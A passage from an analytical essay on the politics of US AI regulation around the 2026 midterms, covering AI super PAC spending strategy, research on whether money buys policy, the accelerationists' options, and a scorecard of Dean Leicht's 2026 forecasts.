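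A single fund is also easy for opponents to target. Two networks with opposite aims tend to spend in the same districts, because each wants to deny the other a victory. Leicht cites the New York primary that Alex Bores lost as an example, and says the sums spent there made some candidates avoid talking about AI altogether.

Those who favor a single large fund answer that Democrats will write any technology law, and that no Democrat can build a majority while opposing unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. They would put all the money behind that coalition. The midterms strengthened their case in the House, where Democrats can now pass a bill without Republican votes, but not in the Senate.

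Leicht replies that money matters most until a politician has a message that suits her own party and enough support to keep to it when opponents attack. After that, a donor is paying to win an ordinary election, which is expensive and depends mostly on other issues.

Research on lobbying partly supports him. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed a random sample of 98 lobbying issues in Washington for four years each and interviewed more than 300 people involved. The side with more money won only about half the time. Policy did not change on most of the issues, so defending the status quo was the strongest predictor of success.

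One explanation is that rich and poor groups usually work on the same side, as Anthropic and small nonprofits do on AI. Another is that existing policy reflects earlier victories by the rich, which is less true of a new subject like AI. The study also predates super PACs, and it measured victories on single issues. It could not detect bills that legislators never wrote because they feared an attack.

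Joshua Kalla and David Broockman found a clearer effect of money in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection of them that the people attending were donors. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when told they would be meeting donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes. In AI policy, access probably helps those who want to block a bill more than those who want to pass one, since one friendly committee chair may be enough to stop it.

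These studies suggest that spending another $10 million on one candidate would be a poor use of money, but they don't show that ten funds with $1 million each would do better. Leicht acknowledges that experienced staff are scarce, and new funds might compete for the same few people. Opponents could also describe the funds as fronts for the same donors, though Leicht thinks real disagreements between the funds would make that charge less convincing.

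Some allies dislike all of the AI super PAC money. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action told The New Republic that he would prefer none of these super PACs to exist, but was glad some of the money supported regulation (*Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*).

### The accelerationists' choice

Accelerationists can oppose all new rules or accept some in exchange for a say in what they contain. The case for opposing all of them is stronger than its critics usually admit. A group that only wants to block federal bills needs few allies. Concessions may also fail to prevent stricter rules later. After California passed a transparency law without audits, Illinois copied much of it and added an audit requirement. A super PAC that spares moderate opponents also does little to deter politicians from supporting regulation.

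In *Failing the Future*, Leicht (2026) urges people who share the accelerationists' hopes for AI to help pass a law in 2027 that includes outside oversight of developers and support for workers, then back the legislators who vote for it. He thinks regulation will come eventually and that accelerationists who have only argued against it will have no proposals ready. Without such a law, he argues, the least careful companies can cause accidents that turn voters against the whole industry, and moderates who like technology will enter the 2028 primaries with no record on AI to defend when a rival on the left or right calls for a pause.

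Some people who share the industry's aims have moved in this direction. In spring 2026, OpenAI published a plan for some safeguards and large social programmes. Leicht welcomed it but suspected it was mainly public relations. The investor Ron Conway withdrew as a donor to Leading the Future in order to repair relations with Democrats. According to Keith, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA, which still wants one national standard, told a panel in December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective".

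Leicht wrote in April that the accelerationists had fought their opponents to a draw. There was still no federal safety law in December, so their strategy had worked by its own standard. But the summer attacks on Hugging Face and other companies fit his warning about accidents, and Republicans had produced only a voluntary accord in response. The terms offered to the industry also got worse between the June House draft and Trahan's November rewrite, which would leave stricter state laws in force.

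The election explains much of that change, and the accelerationists did not cause voters' anger about the Iran war and fuel prices. They can still rely on 41 senators or a Trump veto to block bills, but only until January 2029 at the latest. That strategy is reasonable for someone who expects AI's benefits to win voters over by then, but compromise looks safer for anyone who expects more accidents.

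Leading the Future has not changed course and says it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to UA.News. But its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the midterms that anyone serious about regulation should build a broad coalition, because a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. The group's allies may not oppose every rule. The New Republic reports that the group's Democratic arm endorsed Josh Gottheimer, who now wants mandatory government reviews of powerful models.

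### Leicht's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Leicht predicted that Congress would be deadlocked on AI until the midterms, that Bores would probably lose, that AI would not decide the election, and that a brief opening for legislation would follow.

He was right about the deadlock. After he wrote, the main federal attempts to override state laws were a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, and, as Broadband Breakfast notes, neither was a statute. He also correctly expected accelerationists to try attaching preemption to a child-safety bill. But he predicted that little besides lawsuits would happen in policy before the midterms. That was wrong outside Congress, because states passed new laws and the administration used export controls to restrict a frontier model.

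Bores lost, as Leicht had predicted from the large number of candidates. This was an easy forecast, because almost any candidate in a crowded primary is likely to lose. Bores came within about four points of winning. Leicht also correctly predicted that Leading the Future would get a visible victory whatever the effect of its advertisements, but he did not foresee that its donors would start to leave afterwards.

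The election forecast is harder to judge. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polls in which most voters called data centres a top issue. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. The Cato Institute says 21 of the successful measures against data centres were in Ohio.

The Conversation found that opponents of data centres favoured Democratic House candidates by 48 per cent to 25, but many of those people would have voted Democratic anyway. Leicht was probably right that AI did not decide who controls Congress. He was also right that the results would not settle what voters want from AI policy, since both sides now say the results support them. He seems to have underestimated how prominent the issue would become when he wrote that campaigning against AI might not win any races.

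Nobody can check the last forecast yet, because Leicht expected the opening shortly after the new Congress is sworn in. The lack of a law by December therefore does not count against him. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, he explained that both parties would feel unable to face another election having done nothing. The new AI safety caucus and the rewriting of the FRONTIER Act fit that expectation.

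Leicht assumed that majorities would be small enough for a few defectors to sink a bill, but Democrats won the House by a wide margin. House Democrats are now more likely to pass a bill and have less need to compromise with Republicans, which could make it harder to get Trump's signature. Leicht expected Trump to sign whatever Congress agreed on, because a veto would hurt JD Vance's chances in 2028.

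He gave no probabilities, so his record can't be scored precisely. A fair test of his last forecast would be whether a law with binding duties for frontier developers is in force by late 2027, when he expects the presidential primaries to end the opportunity for legislation.
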